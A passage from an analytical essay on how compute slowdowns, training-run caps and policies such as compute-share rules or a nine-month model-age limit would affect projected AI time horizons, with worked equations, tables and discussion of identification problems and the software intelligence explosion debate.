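| Target | Doublings from 10 hours | Months at a 7-month doubling | Months if compute growth halves | Delay in months |
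|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 2.0 | 14 | 28 | 14 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 4.1 | 28 | 57 | 28 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.6 | 54 | 107 | 54 |

### Capping training runs, or freezing everything

In these equations, the effect of a cap also depends on which kind of compute it limits. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, and take a value of about 0.95 for λ / β from earlier work by Whitfill and Anson Ho. With these numbers, growth in training compute and growth in experimental compute contribute almost equally to the time horizon. If governments froze the size of training runs but companies kept expanding experimental compute at the old rate, the horizon would still grow about half as fast as before, doubling roughly every 14 months.

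If governments froze both, the proportionality would give zero growth. Growth in the model does eventually fall towards zero, but researchers would keep finding improvements with the chips they had. If algorithms are improving 3.5-fold a year when the freeze begins, and β is 0.65, the middle of Kwa's range, the second equation gives a further twelvefold improvement over five years, enough to triple the time horizon. Without the freeze, a seven-month doubling would multiply the horizon by 380 over the same period. The adjustment that Whitfill and colleagues ignore is therefore small compared with the effect of a freeze, though an official might still care about a tripled horizon.

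### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, AI models built with the same methods but different amounts of training compute should lie on a straight line when compute and horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Models built with other methods should lie on a line with the same slope.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes built with nearly the same methods. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

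They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, letting each combination of family and benchmark start at its own level. The shared slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation left after allowing for those levels (R² = 0.906).

The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which was too little for the larger ones. The researchers corrected for this by replacing each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same pretraining loss. R² rose to 0.949, but some levelling off remained.

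The estimate for γ comes from the slope. With a slope of 0.454, ten times as much training compute multiplies the horizon by only 2.8 if methods stay the same. A seven-month doubling multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, which would take about 14 times as much compute with fixed methods. Training compute grew only roughly fourfold a year, so algorithmic progress must account for the remaining factor of about 3.5 a year. That factor is close to an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues, but its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37.

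The test supports the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of training compute but provides no evidence about the second. Models in a family are deliberately built with the same methods, so comparing them can't show whether researchers with less compute would have found fewer improvements, and about half of the projected effect depends on that. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive even for the first equation, since it comes from only two families.

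Fithian found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, which is another problem for a constant γ. If he is right, the horizon should climb quickly with compute in that range and more slowly above it. Whitfill and colleagues take their ratio of horizon growth to compute growth from the years when the best models crossed that range, so the ratio could be too high for longer tasks. In that case, they project too much progress on both the faster and the slower path.

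### The projection for OpenAI

To make a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues rearrange the proportionality:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

They used OpenAI because it has the longest record of both quantities. They reconstructed its research spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, left out the cost of serving users, and converted dollars to FLOP. The conversion required some guesses about which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them.

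The compute projection uses OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute after 2030 keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the continued trend |
|---|---|
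| One-week horizon at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the slow period. Milestones that AI reaches before the slowdown are not delayed, and each doubling after it begins adds to the delay. Going from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon takes about two doublings and adds about two years to the delay, so each doubling in the slow period must take roughly a year longer than on the original trend. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has further to go to reach one month when the slowdown begins.

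The levelling off in the Llama and Qwen results would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the delay for the one-week horizon rises from two years to seven, because each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the one before and more of that compute has to come from the years of slower growth. They treat their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns to compute are diminishing and an upper bound if they are increasing.

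They also published a web tool that converts any projection of compute, in FLOP or dollars, into a projection of the time horizon. A user could enter a government cap instead of a company's budget. The result would depend on the same equations, and therefore on the assumption that the old ratio still holds.

### What happened in 2026

AI has progressed much faster than either path in the study. METR's November update (Kinniment et al.) covers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that such models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The study's continued trend reaches one month in 2029, which puts one week about 14 months earlier, in late 2027 or 2028. The slowdown would delay the one-week mark by two years.

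This is evidence against a constant ratio between horizon growth and compute growth. Before 2026, OpenAI's compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. If the ratio were constant, the fourfold growth in compute that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 should have shortened the horizon's doubling time from seven months to six, not to 3.6. This doesn't show that the study is wrong about slowdowns, because the slowdown it describes was not due to begin until around 2028.

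The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's figure covers all of OpenAI's compute and METR has changed its tasks. But uncertainty about how long the tasks take people probably can't explain the gap. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 would change a time horizon by only 1.2 doublings, or about eight months on the old trend, and the doubling time barely changed in any of his variations.

Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration is also hard to explain with these equations. Its training compute did not start growing faster, so if ECI points track the logarithm of the time horizon, experimental compute would have to account for the whole increase. If training and experimental compute had both been growing threefold a year and λ / β were 0.95, experimental compute would have had to start growing about 23-fold a year. An increase that large seems unlikely, though Tadepalli may be right that more experiments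 helped. According to The Indian Express, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress.

Faster progress also changes which milestones a slowdown would delay. Going from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon takes two doublings, or about seven months at the recent pace and 14 at the old one, so AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2027 or early 2028. If compute growth slowed in 2028, as the study projects, the slowdown would hardly affect that milestone, but it would delay AI's ability to do tasks that take people a year.

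### OpenAI's larger spending plans

OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since the study. In February 2026, it gave investors a target of around $600 billion by 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a 25% increase. A company presentation from the same month gives about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, 43% above the February figure. Stan warns that some of this difference may be a matter of definition, because the February figure was for compute and the later one also covers infrastructure.

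Higher total spending brings milestones forward only modestly if it rises by the same proportion every year. If OpenAI spent 43% more every year, compute would be 43% higher throughout but would grow no faster. The horizon would be about 43% longer at any given date, which is half a doubling, or less than four months of progress on the old trend. The extra money would have a much larger effect if OpenAI spent it late in the decade to keep compute growing quickly after 2028.

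OpenAI's revenue projections allow a rough estimate of how fast its compute will grow. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* says that the company expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, totaling $840 billion over the period. That total is close to the $856 billion for compute and infrastructure, so suppose that revenue and this spending are about equal each year. Spending then grows an average of 1.77-fold a year. If compute per dollar also keeps rising 49% a year, compute grows about 2.6-fold a year, and by the old ratio the horizon doubles every eight or nine months. That would be a fairly mild slowdown up to 2030, although growth late in the decade could be well below the average.

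OpenAI may not be able to carry out the plan. CNA reports that the $122 billion the company raised in March is on track to run out by 2028, and Stan notes that partners are financing much of the construction. A projection based on these figures depends on investors continuing to pay.

### If compute isn't the only bottleneck

Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the only research input because they found this plausible and it simplified the mathematics, though they acknowledge that the choice is contestable. It rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without more chips. In their model, AI that does the work of a million researchers would not speed up progress, because research depends only on compute. They say that their projections apply only while compute is the main bottleneck, or until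 such an acceleration begins.

An appendix adds human researchers by replacing E in the second equation with

E^(1−α) × L^α

Here L is the amount of research labour and α is its weight relative to compute, which they put at about 0.67. If hiring slows along with compute, the original result still holds, and they consider this plausible because the same investment pays for both. If OpenAI's staff instead keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45%, rather than 50%. Labour makes little difference despite its large weight because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute and affect only the algorithms, not the size of training runs.

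OpenAI's researchers seem to value both inputs. In a survey for OpenAI's November report, their median answers were that they would give up 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If only compute mattered, they should have been unwilling to give up any of it for agents. Taken literally, the two answers imply that losing 30% of compute would be about as bad as losing 40% of staff, which corresponds to an α of about 0.41. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that compute matters more than the appendix assumes and that labour still matters a good deal.

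The 45% figure also counts only human labour. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold productivity gain, double what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. If AI's contribution counts as labour, L could grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year.

Suppose L grew tenfold a year while governments froze all research compute. With the appendix's values, the time horizon would still double about once a year, whereas in the main model progress would gradually stop. A yearly doubling is probably too optimistic under a freeze, since AIs doing research need chips to run on and can't fully replace experiments. Even so, an official using the main model could greatly overestimate how much a freeze would slow AI.

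## Why can past data not settle what an intervention would do?

Compute, the number of researchers and the efficiency of algorithms have all risen together, so several explanations of progress fit past data equally well. Economists call this an identification problem. The explanations lead to different predictions about changes that nobody has made yet, such as whether a compute freeze would gradually stop progress or let it continue for years.

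### Two explanations of the same past

Suppose compute has grown fourfold a year, algorithmic efficiency threefold and the number of researchers twofold (these numbers are invented but realistic). Governments then freeze all compute for five years, while companies keep hiring at the old rate.

If researchers drive algorithmic progress, the research equation is

growth rate of A ∝ L / A^β, with β = ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63

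Here A is again the efficiency of algorithms and L the number of researchers. L doubles each year, and so does A^β, because A triples and 3^0.63 = 2. The growth rate therefore stays constant, which matches the past. Compute doesn't appear in the equation, so the freeze has no effect. After five years, algorithms are 3⁵ = 243 times as efficient.

If experimental compute (E) drives progress, the equation is

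growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β, with λ = 1 and β = ln 4 / ln 3 ≈ 1.26

Before the freeze, E and A^β both quadruple each year, so efficiency again grows threefold. During the freeze E stays constant while A^β keeps rising, and progress slows. Setting A to 1 at the start of the freeze and solving the equation gives

A = (1 + t ln 4)^(1/β)

After five years this is (1 + 5 ln 4)^0.79 ≈ 5.

| | Researchers drive progress | Compute drives progress |
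|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in efficiency before the freeze | 3 times | 3 times |
| Efficiency after five frozen years | 243 times | 5 times |
| Time horizon after five years, if it starts at 10 hours | 121 hours | 21 hours |

The last row uses the compute-slowdown study's estimate that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by 0.454%.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that after November 2022 OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while algorithms in the field improved threefold. Because all three grew at steady rates, the data fit almost any split of the credit for better algorithms between compute and staff. More years of similar data wouldn't separate the two effects. That would require periods when compute stalled but hiring didn't, or the reverse.

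Steady past growth can't determine the effect of a freeze, even if we know that compute was the only driver. The growth rates determine the ratio λ / β, but not λ and β separately. Halving both gives the same past growth, but efficiency then rises 11-fold during the freeze instead of fivefold.

### Can researchers replace compute?

Some economists have looked to prices for the missing variation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If σ is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of compute with more research labour. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress no matter how much the company has of the other.

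Their method assumes that companies keep research costs as low as possible. When pay rises relative to the price of compute, such a company uses more compute per researcher, and σ measures how strongly it responds:

ln(compute per researcher) = constant + σ × ln(pay / price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour appears to replace compute easily.

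They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each operation became cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow negative values, so the natural reading is zero. A σ of zero means that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

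The same 27 observations therefore support nearly opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024, when it spent a third as much on research compute as on training, and applied it to every company and year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. It also makes research compute a fixed fraction of training compute, which the second version uses as an explanatory variable. That probably accounts for much of that version's almost perfect fit (R² = 0.98). Whitfill and Wu warn that the second version's estimate in particular could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

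Outsiders disagree about the ratio of experiment compute to training compute even for a single year. In an appendix to the slowdown study, Whitfill and colleagues assume, based on an estimate for 2024, that training takes a tenth of OpenAI's research and training compute. Experiments would then use nine times as much compute as training, rather than a third as much.

The version that ignores the size of experiments has better data, but its estimate of σ falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different way of pricing compute. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means that compute eventually becomes a bottleneck.

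### Does algorithmic progress depend on scale?

So far, A has been a single number that multiplies any amount of training compute equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the most important improvements help large models much more than small ones.

Researchers first removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. An earlier estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000, so these small improvements explained very little of it.

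Gundlach and colleagues then compared two designs at several sizes. One was the LSTM, which was standard for language models before 2017. The other was the Transformer, which replaced it. At a modest level of accuracy the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, but at a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 gives this breakdown:

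| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every size | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Measured in logarithms, so that the factors add up, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total.

This changes what "algorithms improved threefold a year" means. A company that adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only trained larger models would seem to improve its algorithms every year, because its advantage over an LSTM would keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a later design whose efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs as developers scale it up, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

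They estimate that someone limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from better algorithms over the whole period, or about 1.3-fold a year and fourfold in five years. If this carried over to a freeze on today's training runs, efficiency would grow slowly even if companies kept adding researchers and experimental compute. Neither explanation in the worked example accounts for this.

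The largest LSTM run used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the finding concerns models trained with about 100,000 times as much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls an extrapolation of this length heroic and notes that the experiments don't cover better training data or training after pretraining. It considers better data an easier explanation for the rise in capabilities over the preceding year, when training compute didn't grow much. Kaplan's statements about recent Claude models suggest the same. Scale dependence may therefore explain much of the progress up to 2023 and less of the progress since.

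The results also conflict with the study behind the 22,000 figure, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues credited the Transformer with about 20% of the gains, against 72% in Gundlach's breakdown. They fitted equations to published models and assumed that algorithms improve steadily over time. That method can't easily distinguish a new idea from an old one applied at larger scale, and they acknowledged that 20% could be too low if the Transformer had made extra compute more productive.

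*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes another problem with estimating algorithmic progress from published models. Companies choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small tests. If companies with better algorithms use more data, the estimate attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and understates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because their algorithms are good, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

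Controlled experiments find that models benefit about nine times as strongly from additional data as Ho and colleagues estimated, so their study may have overstated the rate of algorithmic progress ninefold. Threefold growth a year would then be about 13% a year. Whitfill presents this as a first pass, since the two kinds of study differ in many other ways.

Ho now estimates that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, when better data and later stages of training are included. If that progress came only from researchers and their number kept growing, efficiency would improve between 32-fold and 300-million-fold during a five-year freeze.

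Compute may also limit how quickly researchers find new ideas. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale tend to need the most compute to find and test. Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Under a freeze, researchers could still test many ideas on small models, but they might discard the best ones or keep ones that would fail at large scale.

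### The case for progress from software alone

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that rapid progress might continue without more chips. "Software intelligence explosion" is Forethought researcher Tom Davidson's term for a software-only singularity.

Sceptics reply that researchers need compute for experiments, so adding labour eventually stops helping. In the standard economic formula, where both inputs start with equal weight, σ sets a ceiling on how much faster research can go with unlimited labour and fixed compute:

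maximum speed = 2^(σ / (1 − σ)), for σ below 1

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ.

| Estimate of σ | Maximum speed relative to today |
|---|---|
| About 0 (Whitfill and Wu, large experiments) | 1 |
| 0.7 (factories in the United States) | 5 |
| 0.83 (low end of Davidson's preferred range) | 32 |
| 0.89 (Whitfill and Wu, different compute price) | About 300 |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, main estimate) | No limit |

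Davidson gives several reasons to distrust low estimates. In the data economists usually study, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. Those data also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. And with better algorithms, experiments need less compute, so a company with a fixed amount can run more of them.

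A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number if the largest models grow too. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is a serious problem for an estimate of zero, but less so if Gundlach and colleagues are right, because larger training runs could then have sustained measured progress even if researchers were finding fewer new ideas.

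Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Ho, who is more sceptical, puts the chance of a similar amount of progress at about 15%. Ho's estimate falls within Davidson's range even though they disagree about how strong the bottleneck is likely to be.

Ho and Whitfill estimated the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when research inputs double. In their model, an explosion requires returns above 1. They divided the growth of algorithmic efficiency by a weighted average of the growth of compute and staff, and got 0.95. Compute received two-thirds of the weight because it takes about that share of research spending. If compute stops growing, only staff, with the remaining third of the weight, can keep growing, which lowers the figure to about 0.32. Using Ho's newer guess of tenfold progress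 a year roughly doubles this to 0.67, which is still too low for an explosion.

The weights are uncertain. The appendix to the slowdown study cites this work for its value of 0.67 but uses it as the weight on labour, not compute. This looks like a mistake. It barely changes the study's estimate for halved compute growth, but it matters more under a freeze. If research labour grows tenfold a year during a freeze, using 0.67 as the weight on compute would make the time horizon double about every two years instead of every year.

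Modellers often assume an answer to the question that the data don't settle. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates progress with constant compute and assumes that half of recent progress came from software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out bottlenecks in training and experimental compute, and acknowledges that it can't show when these bottlenecks would prevent an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes both bottlenecks, along with shortages of human labour and data, as reasons the feedback loop could weaken.

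Another limit, on how much research can be done in parallel, may never have mattered in the past. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two teams doing identical work produce no more knowledge than one. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones, since researchers can't learn from an experiment before it ends. Trammell gives the example of a factory, whose productivity won't double in ten minutes however many engineers join it.

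Trammell calls the tools that let more researchers work in parallel "parallelization technology", and he distinguishes three cases for fully automated research:

| How fast these tools improve | Result if the returns to research are otherwise high enough |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | An explosion, as in the usual models |
| Faster than the technology being developed, but slower than research inputs | A slower explosion |
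| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Faster growth that doesn't keep accelerating |

He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them. If so, even perfect records of past research wouldn't show how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, because companies haven't yet reached that limit. A million AI researchers might reach it quickly, although they can share code and results much more easily than people can.

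### When companies respond to the policy

Knowing exactly what caused past progress still wouldn't be enough to predict what an intervention would do, because a policy can change the behaviour that produced the data. Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), and economists now call it the Lucas critique.

In the classic example, several countries had lower unemployment in years of higher inflation, partly because the inflation took people by surprise. If a government deliberately raised inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and companies would come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the benefit to employment would disappear.

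Estimates of AI progress come from a period when companies expected to have far more compute every year. That expectation influenced how many people they hired, how large a model they trained and which ideas they pursued, so they would choose differently under a cap on compute.

Suppose governments cap the size of training runs while a company's total compute keeps growing fourfold a year. The company could move nearly all of its training compute to experiments, rather than keep the split between the two constant as in the slowdown study. If training had been taking three-quarters of the total, as Whitfill and Wu's ratio implies, experimental compute would eventually be four times what it would have been under the old split. In the compute-driven version of the worked example, this would make algorithms about three times as efficient as otherwise (4^0.79 ≈ 3), which is equivalent to an extra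 year's progress. If training had been taking only a tenth, the efficiency gain would be about 9%.

A cap on the size of training runs would also change what researchers look for. While training runs are growing, ideas that work better at large scale are especially valuable. Under a cap, researchers have more reason to look for improvements at a fixed size, so past data may understate how many exist. Epoch AI's essay argues that they are probably hard to find, since companies would already have benefited from finding them.

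Other reactions would make a cap more restrictive than the fitted equations imply. Investors might expect lower profits and stop paying for new staff, and then the 243-fold gain in the worked example wouldn't happen even if researchers were the only cause of progress. If governments announced the cap a year in advance, companies might rush to finish large training runs before it took effect. Capability would then rise faster than the baseline at first and more slowly afterwards.

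Economists usually respond to the critique by modelling people's decisions directly, using goals and technical limits that should stay the same when policy changes. *GATE* does this for investment by assuming that a single planner makes all the decisions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that a company divides labour and compute to maximise research output, but leaves the choice among all the uses of compute to later work. Such a model can mispredict the effect of a policy if it is wrong about what companies want. For example, a company that mainly wants revenue might respond to a cap on training by using its spare chips to serve customers, which would speed up research much less than using them for research.

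### Conditional questions and markets

Instead of using these equations, officials could ask experts what would happen if governments paused AI development, or consult a conditional prediction market. In such a market, people trade a contract that pays out if, for example, AI causes a major accident by 2035. The market refunds all trades if governments don't impose a pause, so the price estimates P(accident | pause) rather than P(accident | do(pause)).

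The two can differ widely. Say there is a 20% chance of fast progress. Governments impose a pause half the time after fast progress and 5% of the time otherwise. The overall chance of a pause is

0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 5% = 14%

Fast progress precedes the pause in 10 of those 14 percentage points, so the probability of fast progress given a pause is 10 / 14 ≈ 71%. Without a pause, it is about 12%. Anyone who reads these probabilities as effects would wrongly conclude that the pause caused the fast progress.

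The same problem can make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose a pause halves the chance of a major accident, whatever the speed of progress.

| Progress | Accident without a pause | Accident with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 20% |
| Not fast | 10% | 5% |

Experts who answer the conditional question correctly should give a 15.7% chance of an accident with a pause (0.714 × 20% + 0.286 × 5%) and 13.5% without one. The pause seems to increase the risk because it usually happens in the more dangerous situation. Better experts or more traders wouldn't change this, since both figures are correct answers to the conditional question.

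### Randomised decisions and conditional trees

Randomisation removes the problem because a lottery doesn't respond to the state of AI. A government could promise to let a lottery occasionally decide whether to pause, and a market could cancel all trades unless the lottery imposed a pause. In the example above, fast progress would then have its ordinary probability of 20%, and the contract's price would imply an 8% chance of an accident (0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 5%). A matching contract that applied only if the lottery ruled out a pause would imply a 16% chance, which would show that the pause halves the risk.

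A government is unlikely to make such a large decision at random. If it did so only rarely, the market would cancel nearly every trade, so traders would have little reason to study the question carefully.

Smaller decisions are easier to randomise. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve algorithms. Trammell suggests assigning AI teams of different sizes to one well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Such experiments could show how far labour can replace compute and when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. If a company can't randomise, Whitfill suggests finding an outside event that changes its compute but not the quality of its algorithms. A delayed chip delivery might qualify if the delay was unrelated to the company's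 research.

These experiments would improve the estimates considerably, but they wouldn't reproduce the conditions of a national cap. A team with little compute can borrow ideas from better-equipped colleagues, so the experiment could understate the effect of restricting everyone. Reducing one team's budget for a few months doesn't change what investors expect or whom the company hires. Ho and Whitfill also note that testing ideas at the largest scale requires enough compute for a leading training run, which very few organisations have.

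When randomisation is impossible, forecasters can build a conditional tree. They divide the future first by what might lead to a pause, then by whether the pause happens, and ask for the probability of an accident on each branch. In the example, they would ask the four questions in the table above and weight the answers by the original probabilities of fast progress (20%) and other progress (80%). This gives an accident probability of 8% with a pause and 16% without one, the same as the lottery.

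The calculation works only if the tree includes everything that affects both the pause and the accident. Governments might also react to a cyberattack, a secret test result or a rival country's plans. If experts leave one of these out, part of the false effect remains. Adding them makes the tree grow quickly. Five yes-or-no causes give 32 combinations, and asking about each with and without a pause requires 64 probabilities. Many of these situations would be so unlikely that experts would have little basis for an answer.

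## How do modellers represent policies that slow AI development?

To estimate what a policy would do, a modeller has to turn a legal rule into a change in a model. METR's eight-parameter model shows the options clearly because it has a single equation for research output:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

As before, L stands for human researchers, f for the automated share of research tasks and C for compute. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. Modellers can represent a policy in this equation in four ways.

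| Method | Change to the equation | Example | Held fixed | Who might respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change an input path | C becomes 0.2 × C | Reserve most compute for other uses | Total compute, staff, α and ζ | Investors, who may pay for more chips or fewer |
| Cap a variable | C becomes the smaller of C and a limit | Limit the size of training runs | Everything without a cap | Companies, which can move resources to whatever has no cap |
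| Delay a feedback | f becomes its value nine months ago | Keep the newest models out of AI research | How useful a model of a given capability is | Companies, which may finish models early so that the nine months start sooner |
| Change the equations | New values for α or ζ, or a new term | Make companies publish all their research | Very little | Researchers, companies and rival governments |

Cutting an input takes effect at once, but a cap has no effect until a company reaches it. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP per training run, for example, would not affect a company whose largest run uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

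It also matters whether the modeller caps an input or a result. If she caps compute, the model calculates how capable AI becomes, whereas capping capability assumes that result and leaves uncertain whether anyone could enforce the cap.

Changing the equations is the hardest option to justify with data. If companies had to publish every improvement, each would profit less from its own research and might do less of it, but each could also use the other companies' improvements. Past data can't show which effect would be larger because no government has imposed such a rule. The other three methods are easier to carry out, but they don't change the equations, so the Lucas critique applies to them too.

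### Two rules for American companies

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, covers what the United States could do alone. It proposes four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for uses other than improving AI, an age limit on the models that companies use for AI research, and a ceiling on risk. The project simulated the compute shares and the age limit with the AI Futures Model, with either Kokotajlo's or Lifland's median parameters as the baseline.

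Under the share rule, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities. The simulation applies the rule from the point when companies reach the Automated Coder. It also assumes that the safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so capabilities effectively get up to 10%.

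This spillover is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose companies would otherwise use half of their compute for AI research, which is roughly the share in the project's own scenario for the start of 2029. If total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the rule sets research compute back by these amounts:

| Spillover from safety research | Effective share for capabilities | Cut in research compute | Setback |
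|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10-fold | 2.4 years |
| 5% (the project's assumption) | 10% | 5-fold | 1.7 years |
| All 25% | 30% | 1.7-fold | 0.5 years |

Compulsory publication is meant to keep the spillover small. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would be using only its own compute but sharing the benefit with its competitors. But if the publication rules were too strict, companies would keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting the safety share at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities, and raising it once the rules work.

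The calculation above also assumes that total compute stays fixed. Companies that had to serve more customers might earn more and buy more chips, or investors might lose interest in companies that could barely improve their products. Either could change the setback considerably.

Under the age limit, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The limit does not restrict compute, so companies could still build better models at full scale, but they would have to wait before using them to build the next ones.

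### Why the delays fall at different stages

The AI Futures Project shows its projected delays in charts of capability over time. It says the nine-month rule gives faster progress than the share rule at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AI goes through five steps, each ending with a new model that does research twice as fast. Without a policy, the steps take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. Suppose also that the share rule makes research three times slower, which is about what METR's equation gives for a fivefold cut in compute, using the middle of Kwa's ranges.

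| Step | No policy (months) | Share rule (months) | Nine-month rule (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Total | 23.25 | 69.75 | 36 |

The share rule triples the length of every step, so it adds the most time to the steps that were already long. Of the 46.5 months it adds, 36 come in the first two steps and only six weeks come in the fifth.

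The nine-month rule has no effect on the first step, since there is no newer model to withhold. In the second step, the company must keep using its old model for nine months, which gets it through three-quarters of the work. It then finishes the rest with the newer model in a month and a half. By the fifth step, progress is so fast that the permitted model is two generations behind, and the step takes four times as long as it would without the rule.

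The same effect appears with the coding uplift figures Kokotajlo used in August. If AI's contribution doubles every five months, a nine-month-old model contributes only 29% as much as the newest one. Switching to the older model would cut an uplift of 2 to 1.3 and an uplift of 20 to 6.5, so in the second case engineers would work at about a third of the speed. This calculation somewhat overstates the effect, because the rule would also slow the doubling and so narrow the gap between old and new models.

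The nine-month rule therefore slows AI development most where AI would otherwise improve itself fastest. The project thinks people who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development might accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little.

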